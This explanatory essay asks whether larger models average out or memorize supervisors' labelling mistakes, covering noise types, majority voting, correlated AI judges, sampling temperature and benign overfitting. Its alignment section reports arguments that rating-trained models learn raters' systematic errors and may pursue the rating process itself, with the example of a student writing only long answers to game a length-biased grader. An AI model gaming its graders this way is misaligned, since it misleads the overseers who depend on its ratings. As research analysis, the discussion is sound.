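# Do larger models average out their supervisors' mistakes or memorize them?

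## The question and the kinds of mistake a supervisor can make

Many machine learning systems learn from labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with the animal's name, emails marked as spam or not, and pairs of chatbot replies marked with the one a person preferred. The labels come from a supervisor, which may be a person, a smaller model or an automatic checker, and the model that trains on them is called the student. All three kinds of supervisor make mistakes. *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) cites estimates of around five percent for encoding errors alone in real-world databases. A student can average out these mistakes, memorize them as isolated exceptions, or repeat them on new inputs. Researchers disagree about which of these to expect as students get larger.

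An input $x$, such as an exam question with someone's answer to it, has a correct verdict $y$. The supervisor gives $x$ a label $\tilde y$, which usually but not always equals $y$. Training adjusts the student until its outputs resemble the labels $\tilde y$, without using $y$. Researchers then give the student new inputs and score its outputs against the correct verdicts, because scoring them against the supervisor's labels would reward the student for copying the supervisor's mistakes.

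Two graders with the same error rate can make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose two graders each mark the same 1,000 answers, half of which are right. Of these answers, 200 are long, and half of the long ones are right. The mis-clicker always knows whether an answer is right but presses the wrong button 10% of the time. The length grader judges short answers perfectly but marks every long answer as correct.

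| Answers | Number | Mis-clicker's mistakes (on average) | Length grader's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right | 400 | 40 | 0 |
| Short and wrong | 400 | 40 | 0 |
| Long and right | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Long and wrong | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

Both graders have an error rate of 10%. A very simple student could judge a new answer by finding the 25 training answers most similar to it in content and length and taking their majority label. If trained on the mis-clicker's labels, this student is almost never wrong, because at least 13 of the 25 neighbours would have to be mis-clicks. With the length grader's labels, it passes every long wrong answer, because all 25 neighbours have the same mistaken label, and using 2,500 neighbours would not help.

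### Fitting, inheriting and filtering

Fitting a wrong label is easy to confuse with inheriting an error. A student fits a wrong label when it gives the wrong verdict on the training example that carried it. It inherits an error when it repeats the supervisor's kind of mistake on new inputs, and filters the error when it finishes training without doing so.

A student can memorize its supervisor's wrong labels without repeating the mistakes on new answers. One student might learn to recognize right answers and also keep a list of the hundred or so cases where the mis-clicker slipped. It would reproduce all 1,000 labels, mistakes included, but still mark new answers correctly, because the list doesn't affect them. Another student might copy the label of the most similar training answer. It would also reproduce all 1,000 labels, but it would get about 10% of new answers wrong, because about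 10% of the time the label it copies is a mis-click. So we can't tell how much harm the memorizing did just from knowing that a model memorized the wrong labels.

### Random, class-dependent and input-dependent errors

The research literature sorts label errors by what they depend on. Frénay and Kabán distinguish errors that occur independently of everything, errors whose probability depends only on the true class, and errors whose probability depends on the features of the input as well. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, give the current formal versions. With $K$ possible classes, symmetric noise keeps the correct label with probability $1-\delta$ and otherwise picks one of the other classes evenly, each with probability $\delta/(K-1)$. Class-conditional noise allows favourites. A table of probabilities $T_{ij}$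 gives the chance that an example of class $i$ receives label $j$, and that chance is the same for every member of the class:

$$T_{ij} = \Pr(\text{label } j \mid \text{input } x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ of class } i.$$

Instance-dependent noise drops this restriction, so that $P(\tilde y \mid x, y)$ can differ between two examples of the same class.

The mis-clicker produces symmetric noise, and the length grader produces instance-dependent noise. A lenient grader who passes every right answer, but also passes one wrong answer in five regardless of length, produces class-conditional noise. This grader also makes 100 mistakes in 1,000. All of them are wrong answers marked right, but once the correct verdict is known, nothing else about the answer helps to predict whether the grader will make a mistake.

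This last property is the one that matters for what follows. A *random error* is a mistake that nobody could predict from the input once the correct answer is known, which covers both the mis-clicker and the lenient grader. A *systematic error* depends on features of the input or response, so a model could learn to predict it. (Usage varies. Some authors describe class-dependent noise as systematic, because it can come from a steady confusion between two classes.)

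A condition in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) makes the difference between the graders exact. For a task with two labels, let $\rho_+(x)$ be the chance that the supervisor fails a right answer with features $x$, and $\rho_-(x)$ the chance that the supervisor passes a wrong one. The condition is

$$\rho_+(x) + \rho_-(x) < 1 \quad \text{for every } x,$$

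and it requires the labels to stay informative about the truth for every kind of input, rather than merely on average. For the mis-clicker the sum is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 everywhere. The length grader fails none of the right answers and passes 100 of the 500 wrong ones, so the average also comes to 0.2. On long answers, though, the sum is 0 + 1 = 1, and the condition breaks. A long answer gets a pass whether it is right or wrong, which means the label carries no information about it at all.

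Real systematic errors are rarely this clean. Islam and colleagues created more realistic ones by degrading images step by step and having a pool of classifiers vote on what each image shows. Speckle thickens the strokes of a handwritten 4 until its open top closes and it looks like a 9, and fading contrast hides a dog's snout and fur until its outline could pass for a cat's. When they tested popular methods for learning from noisy labels on these errors, two of them, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed in ways that did not appear at comparable levels of noise from fallible raters. Both kinds of noise depend on the input, so saying that a supervisor's errors are systematic and how often they occur does not fully describe the supervisor.

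### Bias, variance and the choice between perfect fits

Statisticians have an older vocabulary for a related distinction. Suppose someone trains many students, each on a fresh batch of labels. The *bias* is the error that remains in their average prediction, and the *variance* is the scatter of individual students around that average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, write the relation, with irreducible noise set to zero, as

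$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

The supervisor who mis-clicks gets different answers wrong in each batch. These mistakes mostly add variance, which can be reduced by averaging over more labels or more student models. The supervisor who grades by length makes the same mistake in every batch, so students that copy it all make the same errors. This is bias, and averaging doesn't reduce it.

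Classical statisticians expected a model with too much freedom to have high variance, because it would fit the noise in its training data. Modern neural networks have a great deal of freedom. A model is *overparameterized* if it has more parameters (adjustable numbers) than it needs to fit the training set exactly. It *interpolates* the data if it fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. The student with the list of exceptions and the student that copies its nearest neighbour both interpolate the mis-clicker's labels, but their error rates on new answers are roughly 0% and 10%, respectively.

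Both of those students match the training labels perfectly, so the labels alone don't determine which one training produces. In practice, that depends in large part on the training procedure. Starting from small random parameters and adjusting them gradually tends to lead to some of the perfect fits and away from others. Researchers call this preference *implicit regularization* because it has the effect of a penalty on unwanted solutions, though no one explicitly added one.

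Some preference of this sort is unavoidable. Frénay and Kabán report the view that detecting label noise is impossible without assumptions and mention a probabilistic model of noisy labels for which infinitely many solutions explain the data equally well. A student that filters out its supervisor's errors must therefore rely on something besides the labels, whether a built-in preference for simple rules or knowledge it acquired earlier.

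### What "larger" can mean

Partly because of that earlier knowledge, "do larger models do better?" is several questions at once. A larger model has more parameters, and it may also have had more pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text before any supervisor grades it. Either difference may give the model better internal features, meaning that the quantities it computes from an input more closely match the distinctions that matter, such as whether a proof is valid.

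There is no strong reason to expect extra parameters and pretraining to have the same effect. Extra parameters give a network more room to store exceptions, but a wide network trained from scratch on 1,000 graded answers has no knowledge of the subject. Pretraining could supply that knowledge, so that a modest number of labels is enough to teach the model to pass correct answers. But pretraining also teaches a model a lot about people, including what tends to impress a tired grader. Better features could therefore make it easier to learn which answers are correct, where the supervisor is weak, or both.

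Model size has no single measure. Hägele and colleagues summarize scaling laws as relating a model's performance to its number of parameters, the size of its dataset and its computing budget. These three can vary separately. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well the raw model compresses text. This loss helps to forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. It can differ between models with the same number of parameters. Even when it is the same, the models can behave quite differently once a supervisor has trained them.

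The effect of scale on errors also depends on how hard the question is. Hägele and colleagues sampled repeated answers from the Qwen3 family, open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and split the errors into bias and variance. They measured the scatter of each fixed model's own answers, so the study did not test how students treat a supervisor's mistakes. Larger models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

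### The dispute in AI alignment

Developers train AI systems partly on human ratings, and people working on AI alignment, which aims to make such systems do what their makers intend, have argued about how rating mistakes will affect very capable models. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the pessimistic case in June 2022, as item 20 in a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, now published by MIRI as *AGI Ruin*. He argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictive explanation of their ratings includes the errors. A model that learns the ratings faithfully will therefore predict high scores wherever humans wrongly give them, and Yudkowsky thinks a powerful system that maximizes those scores will kill the people who assigned them.

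The length grader is a simple example of the first part of this. The rule "pass answers that are right" matches 900 of its 1,000 labels. The rule "pass answers that are right or long" matches all of them and is only slightly more complicated, so we should expect a better predictor to move from the first rule to the second. Yudkowsky calls this a fact about the environment rather than the optimizer, so a better learning algorithm won't fix it as long as it is trained to predict the ratings.

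The claim that copied errors lead to catastrophe is a separate one, and *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue about item 20, examines it. One participant asks why we would lose more than a little value if a model of human preferences were slightly off in a predictable direction. The other replies that "bias" is a misleading word because it suggests that the data are roughly right. An approximation that is roughly right everywhere is fine, but in this participant's view, human ratings are wildly wrong in many regions.

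The length grader has such a region. Its verdicts are 90% accurate on the original mix of answers. But if a student writes the answers itself and its only goal is a passing grade, it can write only long ones. If half of those are wrong, the grader's error rate rises to 50%, and its verdicts give the student no incentive to improve.

The sceptical participant was not fully persuaded, and suggested that enough varied examples, such as a trillion descriptions of happy situations, might define a concept in every respect people care about. The reply was that a model may well learn the concept and still not pursue it, because training on ratings could lead it to pursue the rating process instead.

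Zack Davis presents a different reply in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the more hopeful Simplicia. Simplicia grants that the argument from systematic rating errors sounds plausible "as philosophy", but she cannot reconcile it with evidence that networks tolerate massive label noise. A network can learn to read handwritten digits from a training set with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is slightly more common than the most common wrong one. She asks why biased ratings would then cause death rather than a small loss of performance. She also distrusts arguments that count the ways training could go wrong. By similar reasoning, deep networks should always overfit, since far more functions generalize badly than well, yet something in the networks favours solutions that generalize. Simplicia concedes that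 the digit result may not apply to human ratings, and the dialogue ends before Doomimir can answer.

The two sides are describing different supervisors. Simplicia's reply relies on an experiment in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), in which a wrong label could depend on the correct class "but not on the image itself". Such a supervisor is a mis-clicker who may hit some wrong buttons more often than others, but the correct label is still the most common one for every sort of image. Yudkowsky has in mind the length grader, who usually gives the wrong label on some inputs. Even a high tolerance of mis-clicks is weak evidence about those inputs.

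Yudkowsky's argument also has a gap, because it concerns a student that learns the ratings perfectly. Actual students train for a limited time on limited data, favor some solutions over others, and often have a lot of prior knowledge. Researchers at OpenAI have since found that larger students copy fewer of a small supervisor's mistakes. Whether that is enough depends on how often real supervisors are predictably wrong about a whole class of inputs, and on whether a student's prior knowledge can outweigh the labels on those inputs.

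## What a model would learn from unlimited labels containing mistakes

One way to separate the effect of bad labels from the effect of the student is to suppose that the labels never run out. The student trains on an endless supply of fresh inputs with labels from the same fallible supervisor, and it is flexible enough to represent any pattern in them. Developers usually train classifiers and language models with *cross-entropy loss*, a penalty that grows as the student gives less probability to the label it then sees. The student with the lowest average penalty gives each label exactly the probability with which the supervisor would assign it to that input. So with unlimited data, the only thing that matters is how often the supervisor gives each label to each kind of input. (Finite training sets add a complication, because a flexible student can then fit individual wrong labels.)

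### Two possible labels

Suppose the supervisor flips the correct verdict with probability $r$, whatever the input. A label of 1, meaning a pass, can come about in two ways. Either the correct verdict is 1 and the supervisor leaves it alone, or the correct verdict is 0 and the supervisor flips it. Adding the two probabilities gives

$$P(\tilde y = 1 \mid x) = (1-r)\,P(y=1 \mid x) + r\,\bigl(1 - P(y=1 \mid x)\bigr) = r + (1-2r)\,P(y=1 \mid x).$$

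The mis-clicker, who presses the wrong button 10% of the time, therefore passes 90% of the answers that are clearly right and 10% of those that are clearly wrong. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to the student's best guess:

$$P(\tilde y = 1 \mid x) - \tfrac12 = (1-2r)\left(P(y=1 \mid x) - \tfrac12\right).$$

When $r$ is below $1/2$, the two sides have the same sign, so the more common label is still the more probable verdict. At $r = 1/2$ the labels carry no information. When $r$ is above $1/2$, a student that predicts the more common label would get every clear case wrong.

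The same arithmetic applies to whole rules. A rule that is wrong on a share $e$ of inputs disagrees with a share $r + (1-2r)e$ of the noisy labels. A perfect rule disagrees with 10% of the mis-clicker's labels, and a rule that is wrong 5% of the time disagrees with 14%. On average, then, random noise does not change how the rules rank. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives this as the reason picking the rule with the fewest training errors still works.

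Class-dependent errors are slightly more harmful, because they can make the student too lenient where it is unsure. The lenient grader passes every right answer and one wrong answer in five, so the pass rate is $0.2 + 0.8\,P(y=1 \mid x)$. The student still gets clear cases right. But if an answer is only 40% likely to be right, given everything the student can see, the grader passes such answers 52% of the time, so the student's best prediction of the grade is a pass.

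Random errors mostly increase the number of labels a model needs. If each label is flipped with probability $r$, the gap between the frequencies of the two labels shrinks to $1-2r$ times its original size, while the random variation in an average of $m$ labels falls only as $1/\sqrt m$. Keeping the gap as easy to detect therefore takes about $1/(1-2r)^2$ times as many labels.

| Flip rate $r$ | Remaining gap, $1-2r$ | Labels needed, relative to clean ones |
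|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |
| 49% | 0.02 | 2,500 times |

Van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, get the same factor by correcting the loss so that its average over noisy labels equals its average over clean ones. The correction divides by $1-2r$, which magnifies chance fluctuations by the same amount. They find that this kind of noise changes the constants in the learning curve but not its shape, so with enough labels the student can still learn what it would have learned from clean ones. A lower bound in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) has the same squared factor. It holds even for learners with quantum computers, so a cleverer algorithm is unlikely to avoid the factor.

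All of this depends on the student being flexible. Long and Servedio showed in 2010 that random flips at any rate above zero can reduce a linear student (one that separates the classes with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent) to random guessing, even on data that a line divides perfectly. A linear student has to compromise between inputs, and standard losses heavily penalize labels far on the wrong side of the line, so flipped labels can move the line a long way. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson point out in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) that the problem disappears if the student can represent any function, because it can then match the label frequencies at each input separately. This is one reason to expect larger models to handle random errors better, though the paper also notes that richer models need more data to do so.

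### Many possible labels

With more than two classes, the correct label can survive much more noise. Under symmetric noise, which spreads its error rate $\delta$ evenly over the $K-1$ wrong labels, the correct label is the most common as long as

$$1-\delta > \frac{\delta}{K-1}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \delta < \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

The limit is one half for two classes, two thirds for three and 90% for the ten digits. With ten digits, wrong labels can greatly outnumber correct ones even though no single wrong label is more common than the correct one.

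This makes the 2017 experiment that Simplicia cites less surprising than it sounds. Rolnick and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and added up to 100 random labels for every clean one, with each of the ten digits equally likely. At 100 random labels, about ten are correct by chance, so the correct digit gets 11 of every 101 labels, or 10.9%, and each other digit gets 10, or 9.9%. Wrong labels make up 89.1% of the total, just under the 90% limit. With that mix, a four-layer convolutional network (a design suited to images) classified 91% of new digits correctly.

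Networks train by averaging the adjustments computed from each example in a batch. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the adjustments from random labels roughly cancel within a batch, while those from correct labels add up. Larger batches did make their networks more robust to label noise. They also simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their expected effect on the loss, and accuracy then stopped falling as the noise increased.

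The measurements of how much data the network needed also fit the squared rule quite well. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. Including the random labels, the total rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of about 23. The gap between the correct digit and the others shrank from 1/11 to 1/51 of the labels, so the rule predicts a factor of about 21.

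The same image appeared many times with different labels in this set-up, which might have made averaging too easy. Rolnick and colleagues tested this by starting from 2,500 clean labels and putting the noisy labels on other images instead. The results were essentially the same, so the network must have been averaging across similar images.

Simplicia's example, with 20 noisy labels per clean one, comes from runs in which the noise favoured particular wrong digits. Depending on the run, the favoured digit was the one that networks most often confuse with the correct digit, the one they least often confuse with it, or a random one. The choice made little difference, and accuracy stayed nearly flat until the favoured digit was almost as common as the correct one.

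A student that copied the label frequencies perfectly would also produce that flat curve, so the curve isn't evidence that networks resist biased supervisors. The student's top answer would be right until the correct digit and the favoured wrong digit were equally common, and wrong once the favoured digit was more common. The experiment stopped at the tie, so it never tested the second case.

Larger networks did better in these experiments. With 100 random labels per clean one, a perceptron, the simplest kind of network, classified only 40% of the digits correctly. Networks with more layers lost accuracy more slowly as noise increased, and the convolutional network was the most robust. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a network with 101 layers reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels per clean one, and lost accuracy more slowly than networks with four or six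 layers. This is weak evidence about size, because the larger networks also had designs better suited to images. In theory, a flexible model with unlimited data would lose no accuracy at any of these noise levels, so the losses reflect limits of the data, the training or the networks.

### When the error rate depends on the input

Real supervisors make more mistakes on some inputs than on others. The formula still holds at each input, with the two error rates from the previous section in place of $r$:

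$$P(\tilde y = 1 \mid x) = \rho_-(x) + \bigl(1-\rho_+(x)-\rho_-(x)\bigr)\,P(y=1 \mid x).$$

For a clear case, the student's top answer is right if the supervisor errs less than half the time on inputs of that kind, and wrong if the supervisor errs more often than not. Theorists call the supervisor's errors *Massart noise* if the error rate can vary between inputs but always stays under some fixed limit below one half. The length grader is far from meeting this condition, because he passes every long wrong answer and so errs on all of them.

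A student does not always inherit its grader's systematic errors. Suppose a grader passes 30% of long wrong answers and no short wrong answers. The errors are systematic because they depend on length, but the grader still fails most long wrong answers. With unlimited data, a student that gives the more common label will not repeat these errors.

This depends on what the student can detect. Suppose the 30% of long wrong answers that the grader passes are exactly the ones that cite sources. For a student that cannot recognize citations, long wrong answers pass only 30% of the time, so it learns to fail them all. A student that can recognize citations learns to fail the ones without citations and pass the ones with them, copying the grader's mistake. Better features can therefore make a student do worse, even with unlimited data and no memorization of individual labels, because they let it learn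 an error that would otherwise look random.

*Label Noise* (2024) analyses labelling errors that depend on the input, with any number of classes, and defines a "relative signal strength" to measure how noisy the labels are at each point. Its main result is that no training method does much better in the worst case than training as if the labels were clean. Methods that account for label errors may still help when developers know something about the supervisor.

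### Adding more labelers

Developers often ask several people or models to label each input and keep the majority verdict. Suppose five labelers each err 30% of the time, independently. The majority is wrong when at least three of them err, which has probability

$$10(0.3)^3(0.7)^2 + 5(0.3)^4(0.7) + (0.3)^5 \approx 0.16.$$

On inputs where each labeler errs 80% of the time, the same calculation gives an error rate of about 0.94. Voting amplifies whichever verdict is more common, so it almost halves the error rate on the first kind of input and raises it on the second.

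Overall accuracy can hide this. If 90% of inputs are of the first kind and 10% are of the second, a single labeler errs on 35% of inputs and a majority vote of five errs on about 24%, but the second kind's share of the mistakes rises from 23% to 39%. With a very large number of labelers, the error rate would fall to 10%, and all remaining mistakes would be on inputs of the second kind. A student that has unlimited labels from one such labeler and always gives its top answer would make the same mistakes.

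Labelers who tend to err on the same inputs have correlated errors, even if they never consult each other. If any two labelers' errors have correlation $c$, the average of $n$ votes is as noisy as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

independent votes. This number can never exceed $1/c$, however many labelers vote.

AI judges' errors are highly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people per item. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0%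 of items. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if they had been independent.

Using judges from different companies did not solve the problem, as each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. Kohli estimates that human panels had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, but the comparison favours the humans because people from the same group as the panels also supplied the answer key.

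Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority verdict was right 93% of the time, whereas three independent judges of the same accuracy would get about 98%. On a second set of 300 comparisons, about safety, the majority did worse than the average judge (68% against 71%), though part of the drop may be because the scoring counted ties as mistakes.

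The effective number of votes does not measure how accurate a panel is. Hossain and colleagues found that adding eight other judges to these three, five of them weaker open-weight models, raised it from 1.4 to 3.8 but slightly lowered the majority's accuracy, from 93.3% to 91.5%. The formula measures how much averaging reduces the scatter, and does not account for which verdict most judges give on a particular input. I think of it as a warning about how much confidence to place in the judges' agreement.

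### Choosing the top answer or sampling

A student is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often things happen. With unlimited labels from the mis-clicker, the best student is calibrated to the labels, so it gives every clearly right answer a 90% probability of a pass. Its remaining 10% uncertainty matches the mis-clicker's error rate. If the developer has the student always give its most probable verdict, it doesn't reproduce the mis-clicks. If the developer instead has it sample verdicts according to their probabilities, it makes the same mistakes as the mis-clicker, at the same rate.

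Language models usually have a setting, the *temperature*, that moves them between these extremes. At temperature $T$, the model raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Temperature 1 is plain sampling, and temperatures near zero almost always give the top answer. At $T = 0.5$, the 90% becomes $0.81/(0.81+0.01)$, or about 99%. Lowering the temperature also makes mistakes more frequent when the wrong answer is the most common one. For example, where the supervisor is wrong 80% of the time, plain sampling is also wrong 80% of the time, and the top answer is always wrong.

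Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this in *Transcendence* for students that imitate a group of experts. If every expert is equally likely to label any given input, the ideal student's probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities. If the student samples directly from these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's. Lowering the sampling temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote, which can beat every expert, for instance when the experts know different subjects and guess at random outside their own.

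They tested the idea by training networks with 50 million parameters to continue the written record of online chess games, using only games by players rated below a cap. They then measured each network's strength in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

| Highest player rating in training | Result at temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | Plays at about 1500 |
| 1300 | Plays at about 1500 |
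| 1500 | Does not surpass its training data |

Lower temperature helped most in a small number of positions. We should expect this if weak players usually play sensibly but make different blunders at critical moments. In one analysis, the 1000-cap network's move matched Stockfish's first choice 23% of the time at temperature 1 and 30% at temperature 0.001.

To explain why the third network failed to surpass its data, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. If so, the gap between 1500 and 2000 would come mostly from mistakes that 1500-rated players share. They found that moves in common positions were less varied in the data with higher rating caps, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. All three networks were also the same modest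 size and played without seeing the board, so their own limitations could have contributed to the ceiling near 1500.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later tested the conditions in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using simulated experts whose mistakes they could control. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places and gave each expert a partly false version, replacing true details with others of the same type. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on text by these experts. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its top answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's. This is another example of the many-label threshold, since the experts were wrong 80% of the time but spread their mistakes over many different answers.

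This kind of averaging fails when people share a misconception. Abreu and colleagues propose that a student can still do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know. They simulated this by making experts more likely to state facts in areas where they were accurate. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. But this condition can be hard to meet. If 10% of people know the truth about a question and the other 90% believe the same falsehood, the truth becomes the more common label only when an informed person writes about it more than nine times as often as a misinformed one.

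## How a linear model can fit every wrong label and still predict well

With a finite training set, a flexible student can fit each wrong label individually, and how it does so determines how much its predictions on new inputs suffer. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, trained five kinds of student on 4,096 noisy labels. One feature of the input determined the correct label, 16 others were irrelevant, and the supervisor flipped 20% of the labels on half of the inputs and 10% on the other half. All five students fitted about 99.9% of the training labels. Because of the flips, even a perfect rule would disagree with 15% of new labels. A nearest-neighbour student disagreed with a further 12.5%, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with a further 0.5%, and the best student with a further 0.1%. The best student kept the training labels in a look-up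 table and classified every other input by a majority vote among training examples with the same value of the informative feature.

Nikolaou proves that every student that fits all its labels stores the same amount of information about the noise, which for these students is 0.595 bits per example. Researchers therefore classify overfitting by its effect on new inputs as the training set grows. Fitting noisy labels is *benign* if the extra error shrinks to zero, *tempered* if it settles at a fixed level, and *catastrophic* if the predictions become useless.

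The look-up table is an artificial student with the relevant feature built in. But ordinary training can produce benign overfitting in linear regression, and the mathematics is simple enough to show where the noise goes.

### The smallest perfect fit

Suppose the supervisor gives each answer a numerical score instead of a pass or fail. The student sees $p$ features of the answer, which form a vector $x$, and predicts the score as a weighted sum of them, $x^\top\theta$. The correct weights are $\theta^*$, and the supervisor's score is

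$$y = x^\top\theta^* + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random error with mean zero and variance $s$. With $n$ training examples as the rows of a matrix $X$, a student that fits every label satisfies $X\theta = y$. If $p$ is larger than $n$, infinitely many weight vectors do.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the weights by a small multiple of $X^\top(y - X\theta)$. This is a weighted sum of the training inputs, with more weight on the examples that the student currently predicts badly. If the weights start at zero, they therefore remain a weighted sum of the training inputs throughout training. Only one such sum fits all the labels (provided no training input is a combination of the others):

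$$\hat\theta = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y.$$

Any other perfect fit equals $\hat\theta$ plus a vector at right angles to every training input. That extra vector doesn't change the training predictions, but it makes the weight vector longer. Gradient descent from zero with small enough steps therefore leads to the perfect fit with the smallest norm, or length, as *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) explains. Statisticians call this fit the *minimum-norm interpolator*, and gradient descent's tendency to reach it is an example of implicit regularization.

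For example, suppose one training answer has a score of 6 and two features that both equal 1. The weights (6, 0) fit it, and so do (10, −4). Starting from zero, gradient descent adds the same amount to both weights at every step, so it ends at (3, 3). With 100 such features, it would end with a weight of 0.06 on each. The smallest-norm fit spreads a label over all the features that could explain it, which limits the effect of label noise on predictions but also makes some signals harder to learn.

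### Where the noise goes

We can describe the inputs by uncorrelated directions, each a combination of features, and sort them by the variance of the inputs along each one, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$. Suppose the first $k$ directions have high variance and carry the signal. In the grading example, these could be correctness, clarity and a few other qualities. The many remaining directions, such as small details of wording, have low variance, and their variances add up to $T = \sum_{i>k}\lambda_i$.

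The dot product of a training input's tail with itself is about $T$, while the dot product of two different inputs' tails is zero on average, with variance $\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2$. The student can therefore fit an error $\varepsilon_j$ on example $j$ by adding $\varepsilon_j/T$ times that example's tail to its weights. This moves the prediction on example $j$ by the full $\varepsilon_j$. On a new input, the prediction moves by a random amount with variance $s\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2/T^2$, which is tiny if many directions share the tail's variance.

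Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, count those directions with two *effective ranks*:

$$r_k = \frac{T}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{T^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

If all the tail directions have equal variance, both ranks equal the number of directions. If a single direction has half of the tail's variance, $r_k$ is 2 and $R_k$ is at most 4, however many other directions there are. In terms of $R_k$, absorbing all $n$ errors in the tail adds about $s\,n/R_k$ to the squared error on a new input. The high-variance directions add about $s\,k/n$, as in ordinary regression, because the student estimates $k$ numbers from $n$ noisy labels. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the total is, up to constant factors,

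$$s\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R_k}\right).$$

They prove a lower bound of the same form, so a tail with a large effective rank is necessary as well as sufficient.

The table uses $n = 1{,}000$ examples, $k = 10$ high-variance directions, and a tail of directions with equal variance, whose total variance stays fixed as their number grows. The last column applies a formula from Hastie and colleagues, $s/(p/n - 1)$, to the tail alone. They derive it as the exact large-sample value for inputs with equal variance in all $p$ directions.

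| Tail directions | $k/n$ | $n/R_k$ | Noise term | Exact value for the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.51s | 1.0s |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11s | 0.11s |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02s | 0.010s |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011s | 0.001s |

The student fits every wrong score in all four cases. Fitting this noise adds a lot of error on new answers with 2,000 tail directions, but very little with 100,000. Increasing the number to a million hardly reduces the error further, because the student still has to estimate ten real quantities from 1,000 noisy labels. The rough formula underestimates the error by a factor of two in the top row. This isn't surprising, since the theorem takes $k$ to be the smallest number for which $r_k$ is at least $bn$, where $b$ is an unspecified constant above one, and $r_k = 2n$ may be too small.

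The theorem also requires $r_0$ (the total variance of the inputs divided by the largest single variance) to be small compared with $n$, so that the fit preserves the signal. The inputs must, after rotation and rescaling, have independent components without heavy tails. The random errors must average zero at every input, but their variance can differ between inputs, so a grader who is erratic on long answers but right on average for each answer would satisfy this condition.

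These conditions are hard to meet when the distribution of inputs is fixed and has infinitely many directions, because the variances must fall just quickly enough for their sum to stay finite. Bartlett and colleagues show that for variances of the form $i^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(i+1)$, overfitting is benign only if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$. Benign overfitting is much easier to obtain when the number of directions is finite and grows faster than the number of examples.

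With Gaussian features, even the best possible interpolator needs many more features than examples to predict well. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019) calculates the error of this interpolator, which is given the true weights and only has to fit the noise. Its error is about $s\,n/p$. If there are always twice as many features as examples, the error never vanishes, however many examples there are, and it is much larger when features only slightly outnumber examples.

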